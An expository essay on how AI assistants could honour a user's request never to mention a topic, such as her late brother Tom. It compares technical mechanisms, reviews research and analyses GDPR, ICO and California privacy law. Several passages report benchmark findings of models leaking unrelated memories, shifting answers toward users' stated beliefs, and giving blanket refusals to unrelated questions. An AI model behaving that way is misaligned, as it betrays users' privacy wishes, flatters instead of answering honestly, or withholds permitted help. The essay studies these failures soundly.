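The most direct form of retained suppression is an instruction such as "Do not mention the user's brother Tom, who has died", which the system inserts into the context of every conversation. Because the model interprets the instruction, it may also avoid related topics that the instruction doesn't list, such as the funeral and the cycling holiday. The instruction also reveals to anyone who can read it that the user had a brother named Tom who has died, and the model receives this information even when she asks for a soup recipe.

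The system can instead keep the saved memory and flag it as not for use. The flagged item still reveals everything in the memory, and also that Tom's sister would rather not see it. A flag is precise because it holds back only the item it marks, and she can remove it if she changes her mind. But flagging the saved memory doesn't affect the three chats, the birthday entry or her aunt's email. To cover the derived copies, the system would have to trace and flag each one, and full erasure is hard because it requires the same tracing.

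A category rule, such as "avoid bereavement", reveals less. Many users could have the same rule, and anyone who reads it learns that someone has probably died but not who. It can also catch things she never thought to list, such as an advertisement for funeral flowers in her mailbox. However, a category rarely covers everything about one person and nothing else. A rule about bereavement would interfere with writing a condolence card to a colleague. It would also miss the birthday present, because nothing in the six stored traces connects Tom with a death. A rule about family would catch the present, but it would also catch everything about her mother.

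The system can also keep the list outside the model's context and have a separate filter check text against it. The model that writes the reply then never receives Tom's name from the list, although the company still stores it. A filter that uses simple word matching finds "Tom" and "Tom's". A second language model could also recognise "your late brother", but it would have to read the list.

To avoid storing the name in readable form, a company could use a keyed hash. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always produces the same string, but recovering the text from the string is not practical. A keyed hash adds a secret key, without which nobody can compute the string. This works well for email addresses, because an address has essentially one spelling once converted to lower case. For example, a marketing company can keep a hashed list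 of people it must not contact, hash each address before sending a message, and skip any that match.

A conversation can bring up the same person in many ways. Suppose the system stores the hash of "tom" and compares it with the hash of each word in a draft. It will catch "Tom" but miss "my brother", "Tommy" and "the funeral", whose hashes don't match. It will also flag a colleague called Tom. Someone could add hashes for "my brother" and "the funeral", but they would have to think of every such phrase in advance, and the filter would then also block mentions of a different brother or any other funeral. Hashing also provides limited secrecy, because anyone with the key can hash all the common first names to find the one on the list.

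An embedding handles different wordings better. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An embedding of "my brother Tom's death" may be close to one of "the funeral", but the system needs a threshold for how close counts as a match. In Ohrimenko's deletion tests, a threshold loose enough to find the unwanted facts also caught many that the user wanted to keep.

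An embedding also does not hide the topic the way a hash can, because its numbers have to preserve meaning for the comparison to work. Someone who obtains the stored numbers and has access to the same embedding model can compute embeddings for "my brother died", "my divorce" and "my diagnosis", and see which is closest to the stored one. A company that stores a boundary this way should therefore protect it as carefully as the plain sentence.

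### When the system applies it

A system can consult the record when it writes a memory, when it retrieves stored material, or when it checks a finished reply.

A check at the writing stage would have helped in May, when Tom's sister asked for a letter about her brother's flat. The system would not have saved a memory about the flat, so the assistant would have had no reason to ask in July how the move went. This check does not affect existing memories. It also misses the aunt's email, which stays in the mailbox until the assistant looks it up.

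A check at retrieval covers both of those. It removes mentions of Tom from search results, including those from the calendar and the mailbox, before they reach the model. This also prevents less visible effects, because the model cannot draw on a memory that isn't in its context. The check can't stop a chance mention, such as the model naming a character Tom in a story, because that name doesn't come from a stored item.

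Only a check on the reply can catch Tom's name in the sample birthday card. This check works wherever the name came from, but it examines only the wording, so it cannot detect whether information about Tom shaped an answer that doesn't name him. It also takes time, and many assistants display text as the model writes it, so the name could appear on screen before the check finishes.

Developers can also intervene while the model is writing. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of language models playing the word game Taboo, compares listing forbidden words in the prompt, blocking them during generation, and altering the model's internal representation of the concepts behind them. Blocking words is an imprecise way to enforce a boundary. A careless block on the letters "tom" would rule out "tomorrow" and "tomato" but still let the model refer to Tom as "your brother".

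Using all three checks gives the best coverage, but each needs access to the record, so more parts of the system handle the trace.

### Four meanings of "never bring it up"

"Never bring up Tom again" could refer to what the assistant stores, what influences its replies, what it mentions unprompted, or what it is willing to discuss.

| Scope | What it rules out | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
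| Do not store | Saving anything new about Tom | Using what the system already holds |
| Do not use silently | Letting stored information about Tom shape a reply, even one that doesn't name him | Talking about him from what his sister says in the current chat |
| Do not mention unprompted | Raising Tom first | Answering her questions about him, and using the information silently |
| Do not discuss even when asked | Any conversation about Tom | Saving or silently using information, unless another rule forbids it |

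Her words most naturally mean "do not mention unprompted". Under that rule, an assistant could still stop suggesting cycling holidays because it infers that they might upset her. Some users would welcome the tact, and others would dislike the assistant acting on something they had asked it to drop. The rule also requires the system to judge who raised the subject. If she asks, "What's on in June?", it isn't obvious whether the answer should include Tom's birthday from the calendar.

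The choice of scope matters more when health is involved. Suppose a man with chronic kidney disease has told the assistant never to bring up his illness, and later asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can harm people with kidney disease. If the boundary covers only unprompted mentions, the assistant can recommend a different painkiller without saying why. That answer is safer, but without a reason to switch, he may take the ibuprofen already in his cupboard.

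If the boundary also rules out silent use, the assistant should give him the answer it would give anyone, which would normally include a warning for people with kidney disease. A filter that relies on the record kept to protect him might recognise the forbidden subject and delete this warning. He would then miss information he needs and be worse off than if the system had erased his illness completely.

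The simplest remedy is to exempt safety information that the assistant would give to any user. He would then see the words "kidney disease", but in a general list of warnings rather than a remark about him. The assistant could also ask whether he has any medical conditions or takes other medicines, which avoids naming the disease but works only if he answers. The exemption seems the better default because he gets the warning either way. Users should know about the exemption before they set a boundary on a health topic.

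### Whether naming the topic backfires

In a well-known psychology experiment, people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. An instruction that names Tom might have a similar effect on a model, because the model cannot follow it without processing his name.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The test used 2,500 prompts with one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told the model not to use that word. The model answered each prompt 16 times. Rana also calculated P₀, the probability that the model would give the word without the ban, and found that the average chance of a violation followed this curve:

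chance of violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula gives about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used and about 45% for one it would almost certainly have used. The observed rates were similar, at 5% where P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% where it was 0.8 or more. The ban clearly helped with the likely words, since the model would otherwise have used them at least 80% of the time.

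For the unlikely words, the ban barely changed their probability on average, because many small reductions roughly cancelled out a few large increases. In 942 of the 1,004 prompts with these words, the model's most likely answer obeyed the ban, and the ban had lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02. In the other 62, the most likely answer contained the forbidden word, and the ban had raised its probability by an average of 0.41.

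Tom's name is unlikely to come up in most conversations. When his sister asks for a soup recipe, an instruction not to mention him prevents almost nothing and adds a small risk. When she asks for a birthday card for a brother, his name is more likely to appear, so the instruction is more useful. One-word answers from a small model are a poor guide to exactly how large these effects are in a commercial assistant, but the difference between the two situations probably exists there too. Rana suggests naming a category instead of the word, or filtering the output, but did not test either.

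Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models prompts that introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text, and this rebound was strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic. However, a word may be more likely to appear simply because it appeared recently, so comparing early and later text doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. One of the two largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

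In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers detected a concept more readily when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt didn't mention it at all. Measured at the end of the prompt, the signal from a forbidden concept faded in the model's later layers, while the signal from an openly mentioned one stayed strong.

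The traces also affected the wording of replies. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that text written under a ban stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, even when the model avoided the word. In their example, a model describing a kitchen without mentioning knives might still bring up cutting boards and chopping. Similarly, Tom's sister might get a reply that leaves out his name but mentions grief or a ride in his memory.

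This suggests that the model is less likely to mention a topic it never receives than one it receives with a ban attached, though it doesn't establish that a ban usually makes matters worse when the topic is already in the context. If the system has already removed every memory of Tom at retrieval, an instruction that names him puts him back in the context. In Ohrimenko's tests, one model's recall rose after deletion requests, which may be another sign of this effect.

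Models also follow instructions less reliably while working on another task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested this with formatting instructions, which are easier to check than a boundary. With additional tasks, the models followed 67–87% of the instructions. A final sentence reminding them to follow all the formatting instructions above raised this to 90–100%. The reminder did not repeat the instructions, so a similar sentence might remind a model of a boundary without naming Tom again.

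### What gets through when the information stays

Suppressing information by instruction is hardest when the model's context includes both the boundary and the information it covers. Xie and colleagues tested this by giving models the entire conversation, including the user's requests to forget. On direct questions, GPT-5.6-Luna forgot as requested in 26.8% of cases and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 53.6%. DeepSeek did better, but it also gave the blanket refusals mentioned earlier to 66 of 150 questions about unrelated facts.

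*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian et al., 2026) presents ICF-Bench, a benchmark of 2,000 dialogues that measures a related skill called in-context forgetting, which means ignoring some of the information in the context while still using the rest. The models tested did well when there was nothing to ignore and struggled when there was. Models with better memory were not necessarily better at ignoring information, so a company cannot assume that an upgrade that helps its assistant remember will also help it ignore suppressed information.

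These tests involve information that the model should ignore, but stored memories can also intrude when the user has given no instruction about them. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 18 models. Each of its 200 cases of "cross-domain leakage" pairs a request with a list of 4 to 16 memories (ten on average), some of which come from a different part of the user's life and have no bearing on the request. The model receives the whole list, much as it would in an assistant that loads a profile at the start of every chat.

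Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of the memories, and a score of 3 or more counted as a leak. Every model answered each request three times and failed the case if any reply leaked. The median failure rate was 53%, with a range from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3-235B. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, the rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level, so most of the leaks depended on the particular memories.

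Ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer leaks, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and requests that made models fail. They also counted the worst of three replies, which raises the rate further. Their examples still help predict where a boundary will be hard to keep. Models commonly connected unrelated parts of a user's life through a broad theme, or applied the user's own details to someone else. The second failure would occur if Tom's sister asked how a colleague might spend a weekend with his brother and the assistant suggested cycling near Leeds.

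Silent use may be even harder to prevent. In another 200 cases, the memories recorded the user's beliefs or identity, and the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%, because the models usually shifted their answers towards what the user believed. A model can do this without mentioning the memory, so a check for forbidden words might not detect it.

A low failure rate per reply can also add up. *CIMemories*, a benchmark with over 100 details in each invented user's profile, tests whether models reveal details that are inappropriate for the task. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty, and to 25.1% when it ran the same prompts five times. Tom's sister needs her boundary to hold for years. If each reply had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking it, the chance of at least one mention in a thousand replies would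 be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

### Why developers keep old facts

These leaks are a reason to delete more. The reason to keep information is that an old fact may be wrong for one question and right for another. A former employer is the wrong answer to "Where do I work?" but the right answer to "Where did I work before?" In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) built a system based on this observation, RD-Forget, which archives every message and decides separately for each question which facts the model may use.

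For each question, a language model reads the archive, extracts the relevant facts and gives each one a slot, such as "user, employer". If a newer fact has the same slot as an older one, the system labels the older one "superseded" and normally withholds it. Facts in other slots stay available. Another program then selects up to 2,048 tokens of facts for the answer.

Li and Li compared RD-Forget with two other memory methods, ACE and ReasoningBank, using four models and three sets of questions. In all twelve combinations, RD-Forget was more accurate than the better of the other two, by 1 to 26 percentage points. Withholding old facts accounted for much of this lead. With one model, the full system correctly answered 93.6% of questions about facts that had changed, compared with 60.3% when superseded facts stayed in use. For two of the three question sets, a model from the same family as the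 answering model marked the answers, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the exact scores.

Developers can therefore get much of the benefit of forgetting without deleting anything, and still answer questions about the past. But RD-Forget has a feature called rescue that makes superseded facts available again when a question appears to ask about history. On questions that require combining several facts, accuracy was 74% with rescue and 65% without it, so developers have a good reason to leave it on.

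When suppression is meant to enforce a boundary, rescue could undo it. Suppose a developer used the same mechanism for Tom and labelled every fact about him as superseded. If the sister later asked, "How have my holidays changed over the last few years?", the system would classify this as a question about history and readmit the cycling trip. RD-Forget has a second weakness when used this way. If its first step produces no usable facts, it falls back on up to 20 lines of the original archive that share words with the question. A filter that successfully removed everything relevant could therefore trigger a search of the unfiltered text.

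Both features make sense for outdated facts, and Li and Li did not design the system to enforce boundaries. A former address, for example, is harmless when someone asks for it. But outdated and unwelcome information need different rules, even when the system withholds both. Retained suppression therefore needs a separate label for boundaries that neither a historical question nor a fallback search can override.

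### Keeping the record away from the model

If naming a topic to the model adds risk, the system could keep the record where the model cannot read it. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes such a design. Gumi is a companion chatbot with its own personality and fictional life, and Relic is the software that controls what Gumi may remember and say.

Gumi's shared memory stores only wording that the user has confirmed. When the user asks Gumi to let a subject go, Relic removes the item from future recall, so it no longer appears in Gumi's context, and records the forgetting event in an audit log. A researcher who oversees the system can review these events, but the chatbot does not receive them.

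That audit entry is a trace but not a suppression record, because Relic doesn't use it to stop the subject from coming up again. If Tom's sister used Gumi and mentioned the flat in May, the log wouldn't stop Gumi from offering to remember it. Relic's option to pause a subject is closer to retained suppression, because the existing items stay in storage but Gumi cannot recall them while the pause lasts.

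Another part of the design shows how a model could follow a boundary without knowing the reason for it. When Relic detects a sensitive pattern, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot, it passes Gumi a general constraint, such as slowing down or starting fewer conversations, without naming the pattern. Verì calls these constraints "label-stripped". For Tom's sister, such a constraint might be "Let the user raise family matters first". It would reveal little, but like any category rule it would also affect the rest of her family. The system would still need a more specific list elsewhere to catch Tom's name in a draft.

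Relic also includes a check that can rewrite a reply just before delivery. The design is mostly a proposal so far. Not all of Gumi's messages pass through these controls, and Verì has not verified that a deletion reaches every part of the system. In a month-long pilot with two participants, one of them Verì, neither asked Gumi to forget anything.

### Blocking too much

Any filter that catches most mentions of a topic will also block some replies that have nothing to do with it. Suppose 20 of the assistant's next 1,000 replies would mention Tom, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

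| | Replies | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would touch on Tom | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Would not | 980 | about 20 | about 960 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 39 | about 961 |

The filter wrongly blocks about as many replies as it rightly blocks, even though both of its error rates seem low. This is because nearly all replies have nothing to do with Tom, so 2% of them is a comparatively large number. The rarer the topic, the larger the share of blocked replies that were harmless. If the topic would come up in only 2 out of 1,000 replies, the filter would rightly block about 2 and wrongly block about 20.

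*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) reports similar losses in older, smaller models trained to withhold selected knowledge on request. The models forgot with up to 95% accuracy but retained only 80% of their unrelated knowledge.

Pulipaka and colleagues found a steeper trade-off when they filtered memories at retrieval, keeping only those whose embeddings were similar enough to the user's request. Raising the required similarity from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to 0%, but it also raised the failure rate on requests that needed a memory from 20% to 97%. Leakage fell mainly because the assistant stopped using its memories. When a language model chose the memories instead, leakage fell only from 50% to 31%, but failures on requests that needed a memory rose only from 19% to 27%. Both methods selected memories by their relevance to the request. A filter for one boundary would have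 a narrower job and should lose less, but it would still involve a trade-off between missing mentions and blocking useful material.

The harm from wrongly blocking a reply depends on what the system does next. If it shows "I can't discuss that", Tom's sister loses a useful answer about 20 times in the example. The 19 correct blocks would also cause a problem, because refusing an ordinary request would reveal that the assistant had been about to mention Tom. If the system instead has the model write another reply without showing her the first, a wrong block causes a short delay and perhaps a slightly worse answer. A company that rewrites replies can therefore use a stricter filter than one that refuses, as long as it exempts safety warnings such as the one about ibuprofen.

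## What consent and transparency require

Direct marketers faced a version of this problem before AI assistants existed. When someone asks a company to stop calling, the company can either delete the phone number or put it on a do-not-call list. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends the list. In its example, a company deletes the number of a person who has asked for no more calls. A few months later, it buys a batch of numbers that includes the deleted one and calls the person again. The second call is unlawful, and the company could have avoided it by keeping the number and checking the new batch against it.

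Tom's sister is in a similar position after a full erasure. Her aunt's email reintroduces his name, just as the purchased batch reintroduced the phone number.

### The marketing suppression list

The ICO calls a list of people who have objected to marketing a suppression list. The ICO's *Right to object* defines suppression as keeping "just enough information" about people to respect their wish not to receive marketing. Although the company still holds the details of someone who wanted to be left alone, the ICO says it does so to meet its legal duty to respect the objection, not for marketing. People therefore have no automatic right to have their details deleted from the list. If a customer objects to marketing and asks for deletion at the same time, the company can delete everything except a small entry on the list, and the ICO considers that it has complied.

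The UK advertising code requires companies to keep suppression lists, though UK data protection law does not. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the code, tells marketers to hold limited information for suppression only, because they may get the same person's details again from a third party.

Two of the ICO's other rules would suit an assistant. After someone objects to marketing, a company can't contact them to ask whether they have changed their mind. An assistant that asked Tom's sister every few months whether she still wanted to avoid the subject of Tom would defeat the purpose of her request. An objection also stands until the person specifically withdraws it or agrees to marketing again, so failing to opt out later doesn't cancel it. By the same reasoning, asking for help with a letter about her brother's flat would not cancel her request.

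### The rules in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act, as reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*, applies the same idea. It lets a business keep "a confidential record of deletion requests", but only to prevent the sale of the person's data, to comply with laws, or for other purposes the Act permits. Greenberg Traurig's August 2026 copy of the Act, *California Consumer Privacy Act*, still includes this rule.

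California's regulations require a business to tell people that it will keep a record of their deletion request, but not to get their consent. The business may use the record to ensure that their data "remains deleted", according to the text in Prighter's *Requests to Delete*. Another section reproduced by Prighter bars any other use, except to review and improve how the business complies, and allows sharing with third parties only to meet a legal obligation.

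A separate law, the Delete Act, applies this approach to data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state platform called DROP. By July, more than 325,000 people had signed up, and the platform reached over 600 brokers, according to *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) by CalPrivacy, the state's privacy regulator.

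Data brokers have had to act on DROP deletion requests since 1 August 2026. According to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*, they download lists of hashed identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, at least once every 45 days and compare these with their own records. When they find a match, they must delete the person's data, including anything they have inferred, unless the law exempts it.

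A broker that finds no match for a deletion request must still keep enough identifying information to screen new data before selling or sharing it. If it acquires data about the person months later, it must delete that data. A broker may therefore keep a record of someone about whom it holds nothing else. CalPrivacy limits this record to the minimum necessary and prohibits any other use. Brokers that miss the 45-day deadline may face fines of $200 per consumer per day.

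It is too early to judge how well this works. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* (2026) reports that CalPrivacy plans to review how brokers handled requests during the first 90 days. That period ends in late October 2026.

### Where the analogy fails

A topic boundary reveals much more about a person than a phone number on a suppression list, which shows little except that its owner dislikes sales calls. The instruction "Never mention my miscarriage" is itself health data, and a company that keeps it after an erasure request has kept the fact the user may have wanted it to delete.

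Matching a topic is also harder than matching a phone number. Under CalPrivacy's rule, if one identifier matches several people, the broker opts them all out of the sale of their data instead of deleting it. Similarly, an assistant that can't tell whether "Tom" in an email is the brother or a colleague could leave the email out of its reply without deleting anything.

The most important difference is that people have an absolute right to stop direct marketing, which the suppression list helps companies respect, while no equally clear rule requires a provider to avoid a topic in conversation. If an assistant used Tom's sister's chats to show her advertisements for funeral flowers, she could probably invoke the marketing right, but an ordinary reply about plans for June is not marketing. A provider that wants to keep a suppression record must therefore justify it under the general rules.

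### What the GDPR requires

The European Union sets those rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version. The table separates the main requirements from questions still open for assistants.

| GDPR provision | What it requires | What remains untested for a topic boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation (Article 5) | Companies keep only the data they need for their purpose | Whether a provider must use a vaguer record if a plain sentence would work better |
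| Consent (Articles 4 and 7) | People make a free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice, and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it | Whether "never bring this up" amounts to consent to a stored record |
| Special categories (Article 9) | Companies need an additional justification for data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters | Whether a broad rule such as "avoid health" counts as health data |
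| Information (Articles 12 to 14) | Companies explain their purposes, legal basis, recipients and storage period | How much a provider must explain when a user sets a boundary in a chat |
| Access (Article 15) | People can get a copy of their data | Whether a provider can supply the boundary separately to avoid re-exposure |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Companies delete data if one of six grounds applies and no exception does | Whether a request to erase a topic also covers the boundary |
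| Restriction (Article 18) | In four situations, companies store data but mostly stop using it | Whether a user who finds a topic painful can demand this |
| Objection (Article 21) | Companies always stop direct marketing on request, and stop some other uses unless they have compelling grounds | Whether a boundary set in a chat counts as an objection |

The closest official guidance on assistant memory is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It advises organisations that use AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Developers must design an agent's memory so that people can exercise their rights to access, erasure, restriction and objection. The AEPD also distinguishes turning storage off from telling the system to ignore what it has stored. But the guide doesn't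 cover domestic use, so it is unclear whether it applies to a personal assistant.

Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR, and all processing needs one of six legal bases, such as consent. If Tom's sister asks for a boundary and understands that this requires a note, the provider could argue that it needs the note to deliver a service she requested. It could also rely on its legitimate interests, but the AEPD explains that it must then identify the interest, show that the processing is necessary, and check that the user's interests and rights don't outweigh the provider's interest.

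Neither a contract nor legitimate interests is enough for processing an instruction like "never mention my miscarriage". Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless a listed exception applies, and neither basis is on the list. The most plausible exception for an assistant is the user's explicit consent.

Tom's name receives less protection. The GDPR doesn't cover data about people who have died, although member states can make their own rules. A record such as "do not mention the user's brother Tom, who has died" is still personal data because it concerns the user, but bereavement is not one of the GDPR's special categories. The law may therefore treat the two users' boundaries differently even if the topics are equally painful.

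The right to object could bring an assistant closer to the marketing precedent. If a provider uses stored memories on the basis of its legitimate interests, users can object for reasons specific to their situation. The ICO gives more weight to an objection if the processing causes substantial distress. Tom's sister could argue that reminders of her brother distress her, and that the provider has no compelling reason to continue. If she succeeded, the provider would have a legal duty to stop, and could justify keeping a small record to fulfil that duty. This argument doesn't apply if the provider relies on consent or a contract, because this right doesn't cover those bases.

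Restriction looks even more like retained suppression, since the company keeps the data but largely stops using it. People can demand it only in four situations, including while a company is considering their objection, or when the processing is unlawful and they prefer restriction to erasure. Wanting to avoid a painful topic isn't one of them, though a provider could offer it voluntarily.

### How companies handle erasure in practice

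The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) examines how companies and public bodies respond to deletion requests. Thirty-two data protection authorities collected answers from 764 organisations, and almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. Because the authorities chose different kinds of organisation and some surveys were voluntary, the results don't show how AI companies behave.

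Several problems with how organisations handle deletion are still relevant to AI assistants. Some organisations let people close an online account but kept the data in their internal systems. Others partially masked the data or pseudonymised it, which means substituting a code for identifying details. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not accept these methods as deletion. A provider that replaced "miscarriage" with a coded value linked to the user's account therefore should not describe the topic as erased.

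Thirteen authorities found that some organisations gave people too little information about erasure. As good practice, the EDPB recommends that organisations explain the consequences of permanent deletion and let people request access to the data first if they want to know what will be deleted. The explanation would be valuable to Tom's sister, because she needs to know that an erased topic can return. Access should remain optional, since seeing the data would expose her to the topic again.

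In March 2026, the EDPB started a coordinated action with 25 authorities on transparency, the duty to tell people how their data is used, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose* (2026). Several cases pending before the EU's Court of Justice in February, including one about a diocese's baptism register, may clarify when an organisation can refuse erasure.

### The argument for keeping a record without asking

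Suppose a user asks for erasure and the provider wants to keep a suppression record without asking her. It could argue as follows:

1. The user wants the topic gone.
2. Only a record can prevent its return.
3. The record is minimal.
4. The record serves no other purpose.
5. Therefore, the provider may keep the record without asking.

A user who wants a topic "gone" could mean gone from the assistant's replies or gone from its storage. For example, a woman who shares a laptop with her husband and hasn't told him about a miscarriage may have asked for erasure because she doesn't want the word to appear anywhere in her account. Even if most users care more about replies than storage, the provider can't identify the others without asking.

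Preventing the topic's return also doesn't always require a record. After a perfect erasure, a record would help only if the topic were entered again or came up by chance. A general rule against raising anyone's health unprompted could prevent some of these cases without storing anything about a particular user. But that rule would not prevent a suggestion about Tom's birthday, so the provider can reasonably argue that some boundaries need their own record.

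The EDPB advises organisations that can't safely edit their backups to keep track of deletion requests, so that they can apply them again if they restore an old copy. This gives the provider some support, because such a record is kept specifically to prevent deleted data from returning. However, the record could identify deleted items by number, and the organisation could discard it once the last old backup has expired, whereas a topic boundary has to describe the topic in some form and has no natural end date. A topic boundary is also less reliable because a model may ignore it, which makes it harder to show that keeping it is necessary.

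Even a one-word record can be very sensitive. After an otherwise complete erasure, "miscarriage" may be the most private item left in the account. The provider can answer that data minimisation only limits it to the data its purpose requires, so a one-word record might well be minimal in the legal sense even if it isn't harmless. The provider would still need the additional justification that the law requires for health data.

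A provider that says the record serves no other purpose is making a promise only about its own conduct. It can separate the record from advertising and training, and a law like California's can prohibit other uses, but neither guarantees that an employer, a family member, a thief or a court will never see the record. All stored data carries this risk, but this user asked the provider to store less.

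Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow without a legal basis for acting on the user's presumed wishes. Marketing companies have one, because they must respect objections. An assistant provider might be able to rely on legitimate interests for a boundary about Tom. A boundary about a miscarriage would most likely require explicit consent, which the provider can't obtain without asking the user. The argument therefore fails for health topics and is uncertain for others.

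### The argument for erasing the boundary too

The opposing argument is that a boundary naming a topic is personal data about the user, and she has asked the provider to erase everything about that topic. The provider has to delete the boundary too, unless it can show that one of the GDPR's five exceptions applies. These cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims.

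The best argument for keeping a suppression entry is that some users make two requests at once. "Never bring up Tom again, and delete everything about him" asks the provider both to erase information and to avoid a subject in future. The provider can't fully satisfy both requests. In the ICO's example of a customer who objects to marketing and asks for deletion, keeping a small entry is an acceptable way to reconcile the two. A provider could argue that the data recording the user's boundary is still necessary because it serves a purpose the user chose.

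This reply works only if she has set a boundary, and pressing "delete" on a saved memory doesn't tell the assistant how to behave in future. It also stops working if she later asks the provider to delete the boundary, because no instruction is left to respect. A marketing company could refuse a similar request and keep the person's entry on its suppression list, since the ICO recognises no automatic right to have it deleted. An assistant provider without a comparable legal duty would find it much harder to refuse.

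Each argument depends on a guess about what the user wants, and the provider can avoid guessing by asking her. Asking is easier for an assistant than for a marketing company, which would have to contact someone who had asked not to be contacted. The user is already in the conversation or the settings when she makes her request, and the assistant can ask whether to keep a record without repeating the topic. If she closes her account, the provider doesn't need to ask, because there will be no more replies for the record to affect.

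### What valid consent would need

Valid consent requires users to make a separate choice about the suppression record, because agreeing to the terms of service or switching on memory is too general. It is less clear whether "Never bring up my miscarriage" would be enough. The request is explicit about replies, but a user who doesn't realise that the assistant must store a note to follow it hasn't agreed to that note. It is safer for the assistant to explain this and ask her to confirm.

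The provider also has to name the purpose of keeping the record, which here is to avoid the topic in replies. Consent to that purpose would not cover advertising or model training. Some providers keep their training controls separate from their memory settings, so when users agree, the provider should tell them whether the record, or the chat in which they requested it, could be used for training.

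The GDPR requires companies to state how long they will store data or, if that isn't possible, how they will decide. "Until you remove it or close your account" would meet this requirement better than "as long as necessary". An automatic expiry date would be a poor choice for many boundaries, because the assistant could bring the topic up again on the day the record expired. The provider should also say how long copies may remain in backups after the user removes the record.

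Users must be free to refuse a suppression record without losing access to other parts of the service. Someone who refuses should still be able to have the topic erased and keep using memory for other things. She would lose protection against the topic's return, but that is an unavoidable result of having no record, not a penalty. If the provider turned off all of her memory in response, it would be pressuring her to agree.

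Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If one click creates the record, users shouldn't have to write to customer support to delete it. Before they delete it, the provider should warn them that the topic may come up again. Once a user withdraws consent, the provider can't claim a different legal basis for keeping the record, a practice the ICO considers unfair in marketing. The provider must be able to prove that the user consented, but it can do this by keeping the date and the wording of the consent question, without the topic.

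### Who else may see the record

A user may agree to the record because she trusts the provider, without considering who else can see it. At work, this could include her employer. The AEPD recommends that organisations be able to search an agent's memory, and that they keep a log of who has accessed it. These controls help an organisation find and delete personal data, but they could also help an administrator find an employee's request not to discuss a miscarriage. The AEPD warns that activity logs can turn into excessive surveillance, and suggests that components shared between tasks should not log prompt content.

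Employers may also decide how long the record of a request lasts. In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, workspace administrators control how long the service keeps content, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). An employee who sets a boundary in a work account should be told what administrators can see and who can delete the record. If the provider can't keep the boundary private from the employer, she may be better off not setting it there.

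For children, the person with access may be a parent. A teenager might ask an assistant to stop mentioning an eating disorder that her parents don't know about. If they can open her account, they may find that instruction in her settings. They might also request her data on her behalf. Seven authorities in the EDPB's study found that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionate share of erasure requests, so requests through a parent are plausible. Whether a parent is entitled to see a particular record can depend on the child's age and on national law.

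A partner who knows the password to a shared laptop could open the same settings, or ask the assistant what the user has told it to avoid. Data protection law offers little help here because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, but the provider remains responsible for the security of its service. It could ask for the account password again before showing the list, and the assistant could decline to recite it in a chat.

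Data exports can also reveal the topics a user has asked the assistant to avoid. The user has a right to a copy of this list, so the provider can't leave it out of every export. But a person who downloads her chat history to move to another assistant may not expect the file to contain a list of painful topics, and may leave it in a shared folder. The provider could put the list in a separate, clearly marked file with a neutral name. Users who open the export themselves would then also be less likely to come across those topics by accident.

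### Retention the user cannot refuse

Sometimes neither the user nor the provider can decide when to delete data. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company over copyright, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

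The order affected people who had chosen settings intended to limit storage. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it covered temporary chats and outputs from OpenAI's service for developers, which the company had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI said the order applied to Free, Plus, Pro and Team users. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or developers whose agreements already prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

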